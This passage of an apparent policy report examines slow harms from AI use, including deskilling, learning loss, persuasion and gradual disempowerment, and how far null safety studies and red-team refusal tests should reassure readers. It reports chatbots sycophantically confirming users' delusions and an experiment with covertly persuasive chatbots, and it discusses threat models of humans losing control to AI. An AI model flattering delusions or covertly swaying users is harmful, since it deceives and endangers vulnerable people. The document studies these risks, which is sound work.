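Within single conversations, the researchers often saw the distortion grow as the user sought more confirmation and Claude supplied it. To study changes over a longer period, they had only conversations that users had chosen to rate. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who submits ratings had changed.

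Users rated these troubling conversations more favourably than average. A person who suspects the neighbours of spying on them may be grateful when an AI agrees. A company that judges its product by customer satisfaction could therefore miss this harm, and training models on those ratings could make it worse.

### Skills people stop practising

The most direct evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, where some examinations were done with AI assistance and others without it.

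Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

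The study did not compare these doctors with others who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter might explain the drop. Zhou also noted that nobody had recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. A study of this size had 80% power to detect only drops of about 6.4 points or more, so it could easily have missed a drop half as large.

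Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI because they had grown used to the system's prompts. Such inattention would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A newer Norwegian trial supports that possibility. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they had stopped (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76 to 1.12).

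Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had not lost skill, but their confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two studies' odds ratios about one time in 14, so the studies do not clearly disagree.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. AI raised the detection rate of the seven less experienced doctors from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it. After they stopped, their rate was not significantly different from the start, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

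Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Three years is long enough for a slow decline to appear, but also long enough for doctors to improve with practice, which could have hidden it.

Even if the Polish result is right, patients may gain on balance. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A loss of unaided skill would matter mainly when the AI is unavailable or fails to mark a growth. AI would also look better in trials if doctors in the comparison group had lost skill by using it elsewhere.

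The evidence of benefit is stronger in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, so the higher detection rate did not come with more missed tumours. The trial measured how well doctors and AI performed together, but did not test how doctors would perform if they later had to read scans alone. On that question, the review relied only on the Polish study and treated its result as a hypothesis for others to test.

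A related problem in schools is that pupils may never learn a skill if AI does the work for them. In a trial published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues compared three ways for nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils to practise mathematics. One group had only its books and notes, another could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints, prepared with teachers' help, instead of answers.

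During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the comparison group, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the comparison group. The tutor group did about as well as the comparison group, so the harm depended on the system's design.

This study is good evidence that a chatbot can get in the way of learning, but the harm it measured appeared quickly. The pupils had only four 90-minute sessions and took each exam straight after practising. The study does not show whether the gap would widen over years of schooling or close as pupils and teachers learned to use chatbots better. The tutor's result also does not rule out a small loss, which could add up if repeated in every lesson.

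### Beliefs

A chatbot could also change people's beliefs gradually, without their noticing. AI is already very persuasive in single conversations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with 6,923 people that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the debaters chose their topics and prepared in advance. AI was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for a charity.

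The same ability can correct false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points (7.9 to 15.3) after people talked to an AI system that gave them relevant facts without being told to persuade them. It fell by 9.1 points when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the AI not to use evidence.

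*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which conversations with AI made people less confident of their political views for up to 21 days. When the AI argued for a view that a person already held, the researchers found no sign that it made the person more confident.

Slow, hidden persuasion has had a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

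Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Here the longer experiment gave the reassuring result, the reverse of what happened with implants and lymphoma. Velez and colleagues argue that studies of single conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

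The trial was large enough that a strong effect is unlikely. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect of covert persuasion could then be zero or as high as 0.12, which is a third of the effect of one open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range.

The result may not apply to a chatbot that people use for years, because the trial lasted eight weeks and covered only one policy. If users seldom mentioned that policy, they would have seen few of the hidden arguments. A chatbot with a consistent slant on many subjects might have more influence, or people might notice the slant and stop trusting it.

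According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), persuasive AI is available to every campaign and intelligence agency, yet there is no evidence of it working outside studies. This is a reason to doubt that large effects are already common. It is much weaker evidence against small effects, because nobody keeps a record of when people change their minds, and a one-point shift in public opinion has many possible causes.

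### Harms to a whole society

The studies described so far could all miss some harms. Suppose chatbots help each student write a better essay but make the essays more alike. No student would be worse off than a classmate, but the class would have fewer ideas to discuss. Or suppose people ask chatbots instead of posting questions on public forums. Each person would get a quicker answer, but the public collection of answers would stop growing.

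Either harm would be hard to detect in a randomised trial because both groups live in the same society. If AI makes everyone's friends less available, people who give up AI for two weeks will still find their friends less available.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that slowly developing harm from AI could lead to a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI system ever rebels. They reason that as AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, companies and governments that rely on people would fall behind those that do not. As a result, people would lose their roles in the economy, culture and government.

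A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can press both to serve their interests by withholding what they provide. If AI supplies most of it instead, that pressure weakens. Losses in one area may then spread to others, since people with less economic power find it harder to defend their political power. Each replacement of people by AI may look sensible at the time, so this could happen without anyone intending it.

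Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest an earlier stage, before AI replaces people outright, in which teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still nominally doing it. The Anthropic analysis did not test this, because it examined personal conversations, not the output of organisations.

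When the argument appeared, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people are unlikely to lose influence in this way if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its users intend. People could then ask their own systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them keep it. The strength of this objection depends on whether people can act on the warning. A company that knows it is contributing to the problem may be unable to stop without losing customers to a competitor.

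People can also have power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they own property, vote and often get the policies they want. If the law continued to protect ownership and voting rights, people who no longer worked might be in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on other citizens' work. Nobody has yet observed how a democracy behaves when it depends on the work of hardly any of its citizens.

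The argument is hard to test as a whole, but researchers can test its steps separately. Economists could track the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. A sustained fall in both, greatest in the industries and countries that adopted AI earliest, would support the claim that the economy depends less on people.

That alone would not show a loss of control. Researchers would also need to test whether governments that depend less on their citizens' work respond less to what those citizens want. They could compare changes in public opinion with later changes in policy, before and after AI took over much of the work. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, though they differ from AI-rich democracies in many ways. If workers' share of income fell a long way and policy still followed public opinion as closely as before,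 that would seriously weaken the central step of the argument.

More direct records would also help. Organisations could log how often people overrule AI systems in hiring, lending and public benefits, and occasionally test whether staff can still do the work without them. If people rarely overrule the systems, that might mean the systems are good or that people have stopped checking, so auditors would have to plant known errors and count how many the staff catch. To track effects on shared knowledge, researchers could measure how much new public writing comes from AI and whether it makes people's answers to the same question more alike.

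All of these measurements need baseline data from before the change. Once every comparable country and industry relies heavily on AI, it will be too late to collect that data.

### Which harms are established

The table compares the main studies that could measure a change over time. The last column gives the difference that each study had about an 80% chance of detecting. Most of these figures come from a simple calculation that ignores adjustments for people's starting scores.

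| Study | Length | Compared with | Difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | 0.22 standard deviations between speech styles; none between use and non-use |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Stopping for one day | 0.13 standard deviations |
| AI companion trial | 3 weeks | Word games | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | Unmodified chatbot | 0.12 standard deviations |
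| Budzyń and colleagues | 3 months after AI arrived | Same doctors beforehand | 6.4 percentage points |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Several months | Same doctors beforehand | 5.5 percentage points |

The best evidence is for AI harms that appear quickly. A randomised trial shows that unrestricted use of a chatbot can leave pupils knowing less at the end of a lesson. Transcripts show that chatbots sometimes confirm delusions and that some users then act on them, but the transcripts don't show how many would have done so without AI.

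There is reason to suspect several slower harms. A randomised trial provides fairly good evidence that everyday AI use makes people a little lonelier, but it is only one trial and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The evidence that heavy use causes emotional dependence is weaker because people chose how much to use AI. One study found that doctors lost some of their unaided skill, while a larger study did not find this loss but could not rule it out. Gradual covert persuasion is the only suspected harm for which a sizeable trial has given real reassurance, and that trial covered only eight weeks and one policy.

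There is almost no evidence for or against AI harms that take longer than a year to develop. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so even its first users have had it for only about four years, and the versions they started with have since been replaced. The first children to use a chatbot for homework at age 11 are now about 15, and it will be several years before anyone can see how they manage at work. The gradual loss of human control is a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, but no one has tested it directly.

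## When should a safety claim about AI be discounted, and by how much?

When a company studies its users and reports no sign of a slow harm, how much that should reassure readers depends mainly on how likely the study was to find the harm if it existed. From that likelihood, anyone can use a short calculation to work out how much to change their belief, without waiting to see whether the harm appears.

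### How far a clean result should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a product causes a certain harm. That is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A study then finds no significant increase. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds by

(1 − power) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

The numerator is the probability of a null result if the product is harmful, and the denominator is the same probability if it is harmless. Researchers conventionally set the false-alarm rate, the chance that a study of a harmless product reports a harm, at 5%.

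With 10% power, the multiplier is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.24, so the belief falls from 20% to 19%. With 80% power, the multiplier is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and the belief falls to 5%.

| Power of the study | Multiplier for the odds | Belief in the harm after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 12% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 5% |
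| 95% | 0.05 | 1% |

Discounting a safety claim means changing one's belief by less than the claim's wording suggests. Someone who hears "no harm found" and lowers their estimate of the chance of harm from 20% to 5% is in effect assuming that the study had 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting harm if it existed. If the power was only 10%, their estimate should be 19%.

Later events do not change the size of this discount. A study with 10% power was weak evidence of safety even if the product turns out to be harmless, and one with 80% power was good evidence even if the product turns out to be harmful. Studies with 80% power still miss a real harm one time in five.

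A weak null result is not evidence of harm either. The multiplier is at most 1 as long as the study is at least as likely to raise an alarm about a harmful product as about a harmless one. Discounting the result can therefore move a reader's estimate back towards the initial 20%, but not past it.

Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors against misreading non-significant results in a note titled *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. The warning is sound, but the title is slightly too strong. Finding nothing is evidence of absence to the extent that the search would have found something if it were there.

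The implant studies cover much of the range in the table. In the Minnesota study, the chance of seeing no scleroderma was 83% if implants doubled the risk and 91% if they had no effect. Dividing the first by the second gives a multiplier of 0.91, so someone who thought a doubling was 20% likely should have lowered that estimate only to between 18 and 19%. The Swedish study was ten times the size and should have lowered it to about 9%.

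Several weak studies can together provide stronger evidence than any one of them, because their multipliers combine if their errors are independent. Ten studies with 10% power each would together lower the belief from 20% to 13%. But if all ten stop before the harm could appear, each has a multiplier of 1, and the belief stays at 20%.

The starting figure of 20% is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. A sceptic who starts at 2% should end at 1.9% after a null result with 10% power, and someone who starts at 50% should end at 49%. The result multiplies the odds by the same factor for both, so people with different views of the product can still agree on how much weight the study deserves.

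### What should lower a reader's confidence

Companies rarely publish the statistical power of their tests, but readers can look for features that reduce that power or make a null result less informative than it sounds.

The first thing to consider is timing. If a harm takes longer to appear than the test lasts, the study can detect it only by chance, so its power is no higher than the false-alarm rate and the multiplier is 1, however many people take part. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that emotional dependence and loss of skill build up over months, and that companies tend to put off studying such harms because the harms appear slowly and are hard to trace to a cause. The paper is based on reported incidents and evidence from other industries, not trials, so it does not establish how common these harms are.

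A test also cannot detect an outcome that nobody measured. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, describes how testing and monitoring concentrate on acute harms, especially suicide and self-harm, partly because these are visible and expose companies to legal claims. Systematic monitoring of users' psychological health beyond such crises is rare. Counting too broad an outcome can also hide a harm. For example, a reassuring total for all lymphomas could have hidden a case or two of BIA-ALCL.

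Even a well-run study may fail to rule out a risk that people would not accept. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would mean 120,000 more cases a year among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, which might be tolerable for headaches but not for psychosis. Someone has to set a limit on acceptable risk before anyone can judge whether a study has ruled out enough. Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that nobody had. US export controls had led Anthropic to take Claude Fable offline for several weeks, and the public never learned what had made it too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

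The product may also have changed since the test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that further training, or new software built around a model, can alter its risks, and that companies other than the developer often make these changes. Suppose a test with 80% power lowered the estimated probability that a product is harmful from 20% to 5%, but the product has since changed enough that there is a 50% chance the result no longer applies. The estimate should then rise to about 12%, halfway back to 20%.

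A change of users can matter as much as a change of model. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies test their systems with a typical adult in mind, while many users are children, teenagers or old people. They cite a survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. A test that finds no harm in adults is weak evidence of safety for a 14-year-old if the feared harm depends on self-control, which is still developing at that age.

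A safety claim also calls for more caution when the developer controls the data. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that companies racing to release products also decide whether those products are safe, whereas drug companies have to run trials under FDA rules. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug regulator knows which trials a company is running and follows their results. AI companies disclose their tests inconsistently and may not document some of them.

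Published safety results can mislead even when no one lies. Suppose a company runs a test with 80% power up to three times and publishes the first clean result. If the product is harmful, the chance of at least one clean result in three independent runs is 49%, compared with almost 100% if it is harmless. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance of harm would lower it to 11% if they knew the company allowed itself three attempts, but to 5% if they saw only the published run. Registering the test in advance or giving outsiders the full records would remove the need to discount the claim for unpublished runs.

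A claim needs stronger support if people will use it to end research. Even if the evidence is just as good, a mistake does more harm because nobody will be looking for it. The Institute of Medicine's advice against further research on connective-tissue disease needed much better evidence than advice to keep monitoring for it would have.

A promise of later research should not make up for a weak result either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

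### A refusal rate

Suppose a company reports that its model refused all 520 harmful requests in a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set. This claim needs little discount for timing or for what the company measured, because the model complies or refuses immediately and its reply is the outcome. The claim's value depends on how rare the feared failure is.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, calculates the effect of a clean test run by comparing a model that fails at some rate with one that fails half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 tests without a failure divide the odds of having the worse model by about 14, so a 20% belief that the model is the worse one falls to 2%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result divides the odds by only about 1.3, and the belief falls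 to 16%.

Kaur also shows that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. With 520 prompts, this is true when the failure rate the company fears is above about 0.13%, because a model that bad would probably have failed at least once. Below that rate, a single failure is stronger evidence. It is therefore a mistake either to dismiss all safety tests or to accept them all.

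Counting all 520 prompts separately may overstate the evidence, because rewordings of one request are not independent tests. If each request has 25 versions and their results are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

A skilled attacker can provide much better evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, an expert's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after the model passed about 4,400 fixed prompts in the rare-failure case. But if the same campaign would also break 85% of safe models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Readers therefore need to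 know how often the attackers would break a safe model as well as an unsafe one, and a company that reports only how often its attackers succeed doesn't tell them this.

Kaur counts a campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the reply to the one before. A company that counted the messages separately would greatly overstate its evidence. In nine public safety disclosures by AI companies, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

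A company can fix most of these problems within a normal release schedule by running more varied prompts, publishing the counts, and repeating the tests on each new version.

### Low emotional reliance after four weeks

Suppose a company runs a four-week trial with 981 people, the same number as in the four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI. It randomly assigns them to use a chatbot or go without one. It finds no significant difference in loneliness and announces that its product does not make people emotionally reliant or isolated.

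If the chatbot had made people lonelier by 0.4 standard deviations within the four weeks, this trial would almost certainly have detected it, so a reader can almost rule out that harm. But if the same 0.4 built up evenly over a year, the difference after four weeks would be only 0.03 standard deviations, and the trial would have about an 8% chance of detecting it. A reader who thought this slower harm was 20% likely should lower that estimate by less than one percentage point.

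Adding participants could compensate, but very inefficiently. It would take about 33,000 people to detect a difference of 0.03 with 80% power, compared with about 200, plus some extra for dropouts, to detect the full difference of 0.4 at the end of a year.

The real trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, and its participants used the chatbot too little for the trial to show what happens to someone who talks to one for hours.

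Averages can also hide a few severe cases. Even if none of the 981 people became seriously dependent, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 327 by the rule of three, or 3.7 million people among 1.2 billion. The announcement would be accurate if it said that four weeks of light use did not make the average person much lonelier, but it deserves almost no weight as a claim about years of use.

### No loss of skill

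In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, researchers concluded that experienced doctors had not lost skill after using AI. This claim deserves more weight than the one about reliance. The researchers measured the right thing by comparing how often the doctors found growths without AI before and after using it, and the trial lasted several months, which gave a loss some time to develop.

The remaining discount depends on the size of the loss in question. The trial had about 80% power to detect a fall of 5.5 percentage points in the detection rate, so if we gave a fall that large a 20% chance before the trial, the null result should lower it to 5%. For a fall half that size, the power was about 29%, so the same 20% should drop only to 16%. Whether the smaller loss is tolerable depends on how often doctors have to work without the system or catch what it misses.

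These figures make the trial look somewhat stronger than it is because they treat the examinations as independent, although only six experienced doctors performed them. They also describe doctors who had stopped using AI, but a hospital that uses AI on most days needs to know how its doctors perform on the few days when it is unavailable.

The claim should not extend to trainees. Williams and Scurrell suspect that handing over a skill does more damage while a person is still learning it than after it is well established. They call this a priority for measurement rather than a finding. The Turkish mathematics trial, in which pupils learned less after practising with an ordinary chatbot, lends it some support.

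### Does the comparison with implants hold?

Many writers have compared AI regulation with medicine. In May 2026, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said new models should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that followed rejected such a requirement, though a writer in Just Security thought the government cybersecurity benchmark it created could support one later.

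Supporters of the medical parallel value it mainly as a way to get evidence. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until companies had to study them to enter the market, and that AI may be similar. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws on medicine and other fields to argue that testing before release must be followed by monitoring. Kaur instead argues that the thalidomide disaster taught medicine to limit each claim to what the trial had the power to show, not to dismiss trials as useless.

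Implants appear in this literature for another reason, the liability of certifiers. Winau, Kaiser and colleagues, in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, discuss a woman who received faulty implants made of industrial silicone. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she sought damages from TÜV Rheinland, which had assessed its compliance. Winau and colleagues ask whether the bodies that certify AI systems should be liable in similar cases. None of these authors discusses the studies of implants and disease, so their work does not support comparing those studies with AI tests. The strength of that comparison depends on how similar the two are.

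A slow harm from AI should be easier to stop, once someone has found it, than one from breast implants, because a company can change a model for all its users at once. Claude Fable, for example, returned from its weeks offline with new restrictions. Allergan's 2019 recall could not take back the implants already in women's bodies. But changing a model will not restore a lost skill or a neglected friendship, and a developer cannot recall a model whose files it has released for anyone to download.

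AI companies also keep logs of who used a product, when, and for how long, which is a better record of exposure than most implant researchers had. But the companies hold these logs, and the logs do not record what happens to users away from the screen.

Other differences make slow harms from AI harder to find. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against drug-style approval, notes that models are often released and retired within 10 to 15 months. Some versions last only weeks. If a version doubled the risk of some problem while in use, but was available for only 10 weeks of a year-long study, the relative risk for the whole year would be about 1.2. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can pool data on a drug or a hip implant because every patient received much the same product.

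Comparison groups for AI are also disappearing. Only about 1% of American women had breast implants, so researchers could easily find similar women without them. Once most people use AI, those who do not will differ from users in other ways. They may be older, poorer or averse to technology, and any of these could affect how lonely or skilled they are. Researchers can still pay people to stop using AI for a while, but that measures the effect of stopping after years of use, which may differ from the effect of never starting.

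Researchers also know less about what to look for with AI. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators know where most dangers lie and routinely check for liver damage, for example. AI has no established list of dangers to check, so its developers are more likely to fail to measure the important outcome. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes a similar point by comparing AI with environmental health. It describes AI's harms as both acute and cumulative, and the science of measuring them as immature.

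On balance, these differences mean that the implant case understates how hard slow harms are to detect and overstates how hard they are to correct. Both points bear on what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody understands its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is too embedded in society to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people deploy a technology and build social and economic life around it.

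Implants fit the pattern Collingridge described. In 1962 the developers could easily have changed the design, but by the time the FDA restricted gel implants, more than a million American women had them. The dilemma also applies to AI, even though software is easy to alter, because the difficulty is social as well as technical. A hospital that has cut its staff because AI reads its scans cannot easily go back, even if switching the system off takes a minute. Accepting weak reassurance does the most harm early on, when tests show the least and changing course is still easy.

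### Hindsight

Silicone breast implants are a single case, chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often early safety assurances fail. Picking one product with a missed cancer from a century of new products does not justify concluding that early assurances are worthless.

But the calculation at the start of this section does not depend on the outcome, and people could have done it at the time. Gabriel and colleagues had worked out by 1994 how large a study of scleroderma would have to be. The Institute of Medicine's committee could have applied the rule of three to the three lymphoma studies it cited in 1999. Even if none of the lymphomas in those 48,000 person-years was ALCL, the studies could not exclude a rate of 6 cases per 100,000 women a year. That is at least 20 times the rate that Dutch researchers estimated in 2008. Safety claims about autoimmune disease, where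 the evidence is still contested, should have been discounted in the same way, even if every later study had found nothing.

Many early assurances do hold up, as the calculation predicts. If one product in five is harmful and companies test all of them with 10% power, about 81% of the products with clean results will be harmless. A long record of correct assurances can therefore come from tests that provide almost no evidence of safety. Judging the tests requires checking how often they caught the harmful products.

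The early assurance about mobile phones is a good example of one that has lasted. Hansen and Tickner reviewed the evidence on phones and health in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. Most expert bodies thought phones were probably not a hazard in the first ten years of use, but several said there was too little information about longer use. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones did not increase brain cancer even after ten years or more. The earlier caution was reasonable. The experts limited their assurance to the period researchers had studied and asked for more research, which later provided the missing evidence on longer use.

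### The cost of false alarms

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, to see how often governments regulate a danger that does not exist. They judged only four to be false alarms: the US swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was unsettled. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

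That conclusion is stronger than their method allows. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected that the criteria in an earlier publication of the same analysis could label a risk "real" without demonstrated harm, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a cause. Hansen and Tickner also called an alarm false only when they were highly confident that no danger existed, and studies can hardly ever rule out a small risk. Their list shows that critics often call an alarm false too soon, but four out of 88 does not measure how often precaution goes wrong.

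The review also counted only alarms that led to government action, so it left out costs that arise in other ways, such as the lawsuits that accounted for much of the cost of the implant scare. Angell (1996), in *Science on Trial*, called the implant scare the most extreme of several American alarms, some about real hazards and others about exaggerated or unproven ones. In the text the Manhattan Institute published, Angell wrote that when the FDA acted in 1992, there was no good scientific evidence for or against a link between implants and disease throughout the body. Doctors with untested theories nevertheless earned good money as expert witnesses for the women who sued.

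Angell's account is a warning against treating missing evidence of safety as evidence of harm. A jury that reasoned "nobody has shown implants to be safe, so they probably made her ill" would be making the Institute of Medicine's later mistake in reverse. Neither inference follows from the calculation. If a study had almost no power, readers should keep the estimate they had reason to hold before it, which for many feared harms is a fairly low probability.

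Opponents of drug-style approval for AI stress the harm that delay can cause. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure or angina until 1978. It cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying the release of an AI model could likewise delay better diagnoses or new drugs. AEI, a think tank, adds that AI models are not drugs, so the FDA's method suits them poorly.

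These are good arguments against making every model wait for proof of long-term safety, but they do not make a weak test stronger evidence of safety. A regulator can allow a product to be sold without letting the company advertise it as free of harms that develop slowly.

Kaur's rule for deciding when the remaining doubt should stop a release is to compare how bad it would be to release a harmful model with how bad it would be to delay a harmless one. At a 19% chance of harm, delay makes sense only if the first mistake would be at least four times as bad as the second. At 5%, it would have to be 19 times as bad. Discounting a weak test raises the estimated chance of harm and so strengthens the case for delay, but the decision still depends on how bad each mistake would be.

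A much smaller chance of harm can justify a cheaper precaution. If continuing to study a product costs a thousandth as much as the harm it might reveal, even a 1% chance of that harm justifies the research, provided the research has a reasonable chance of finding it. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine's committee could have recommended that implants stay on sale and that researchers keep following the women who already had them, instead of choosing between a ban and declaring the question closed.

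## What follow-up after release is required of AI, and would it catch slow harms?

An AI product can stay on sale while researchers keep studying it, but only if someone is required to do the research. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on what AI companies must do after release. As of December 2026, none of the laws discussed here requires a company to follow a group of users over time and compare them with similar people who do not use its product. They mainly require companies to report sudden, serious events.

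### What the laws require

| Law | Reporting starts | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | The same | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
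| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| California's SB 243 | July 2027 | No event; operators report once a year | Yearly |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring continuing study. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, will have to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026).

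Most chatbots fall outside the high-risk group. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models behind them have had separate duties since August 2025, including tracking and reporting serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, and companies that sign it agree to keep monitoring their models after release. It concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation.

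The EU's definition of a serious incident could include some gradual harms. It covers events that lead "directly or indirectly" to serious harm to a person's health, and the code includes mental health. A user hospitalized with psychosis after months of conversations with a chatbot might count. But the company would have to learn of the case and see a likely connection to its model. A single case can rarely establish that connection, because some users would have become ill anyway. Loneliness or the loss of a skill would seldom be serious enough to report.

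According to Goodwin (2025), SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and focuses on catastrophes. Its critical safety incidents include the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, if someone dies or is injured as a result, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". This is a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Slow harms don't happen in a single incident, so the law would probably not require a report if a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides in 500 separate conversations.

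According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. This spares companies from reporting many false alarms, but regulators will also hear of fewer near misses.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use those powers to ask for better data, but an act meant to prevent catastrophes is a weak basis for requiring a study of lonely users.

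California's other law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), comes closer to addressing slow harms. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

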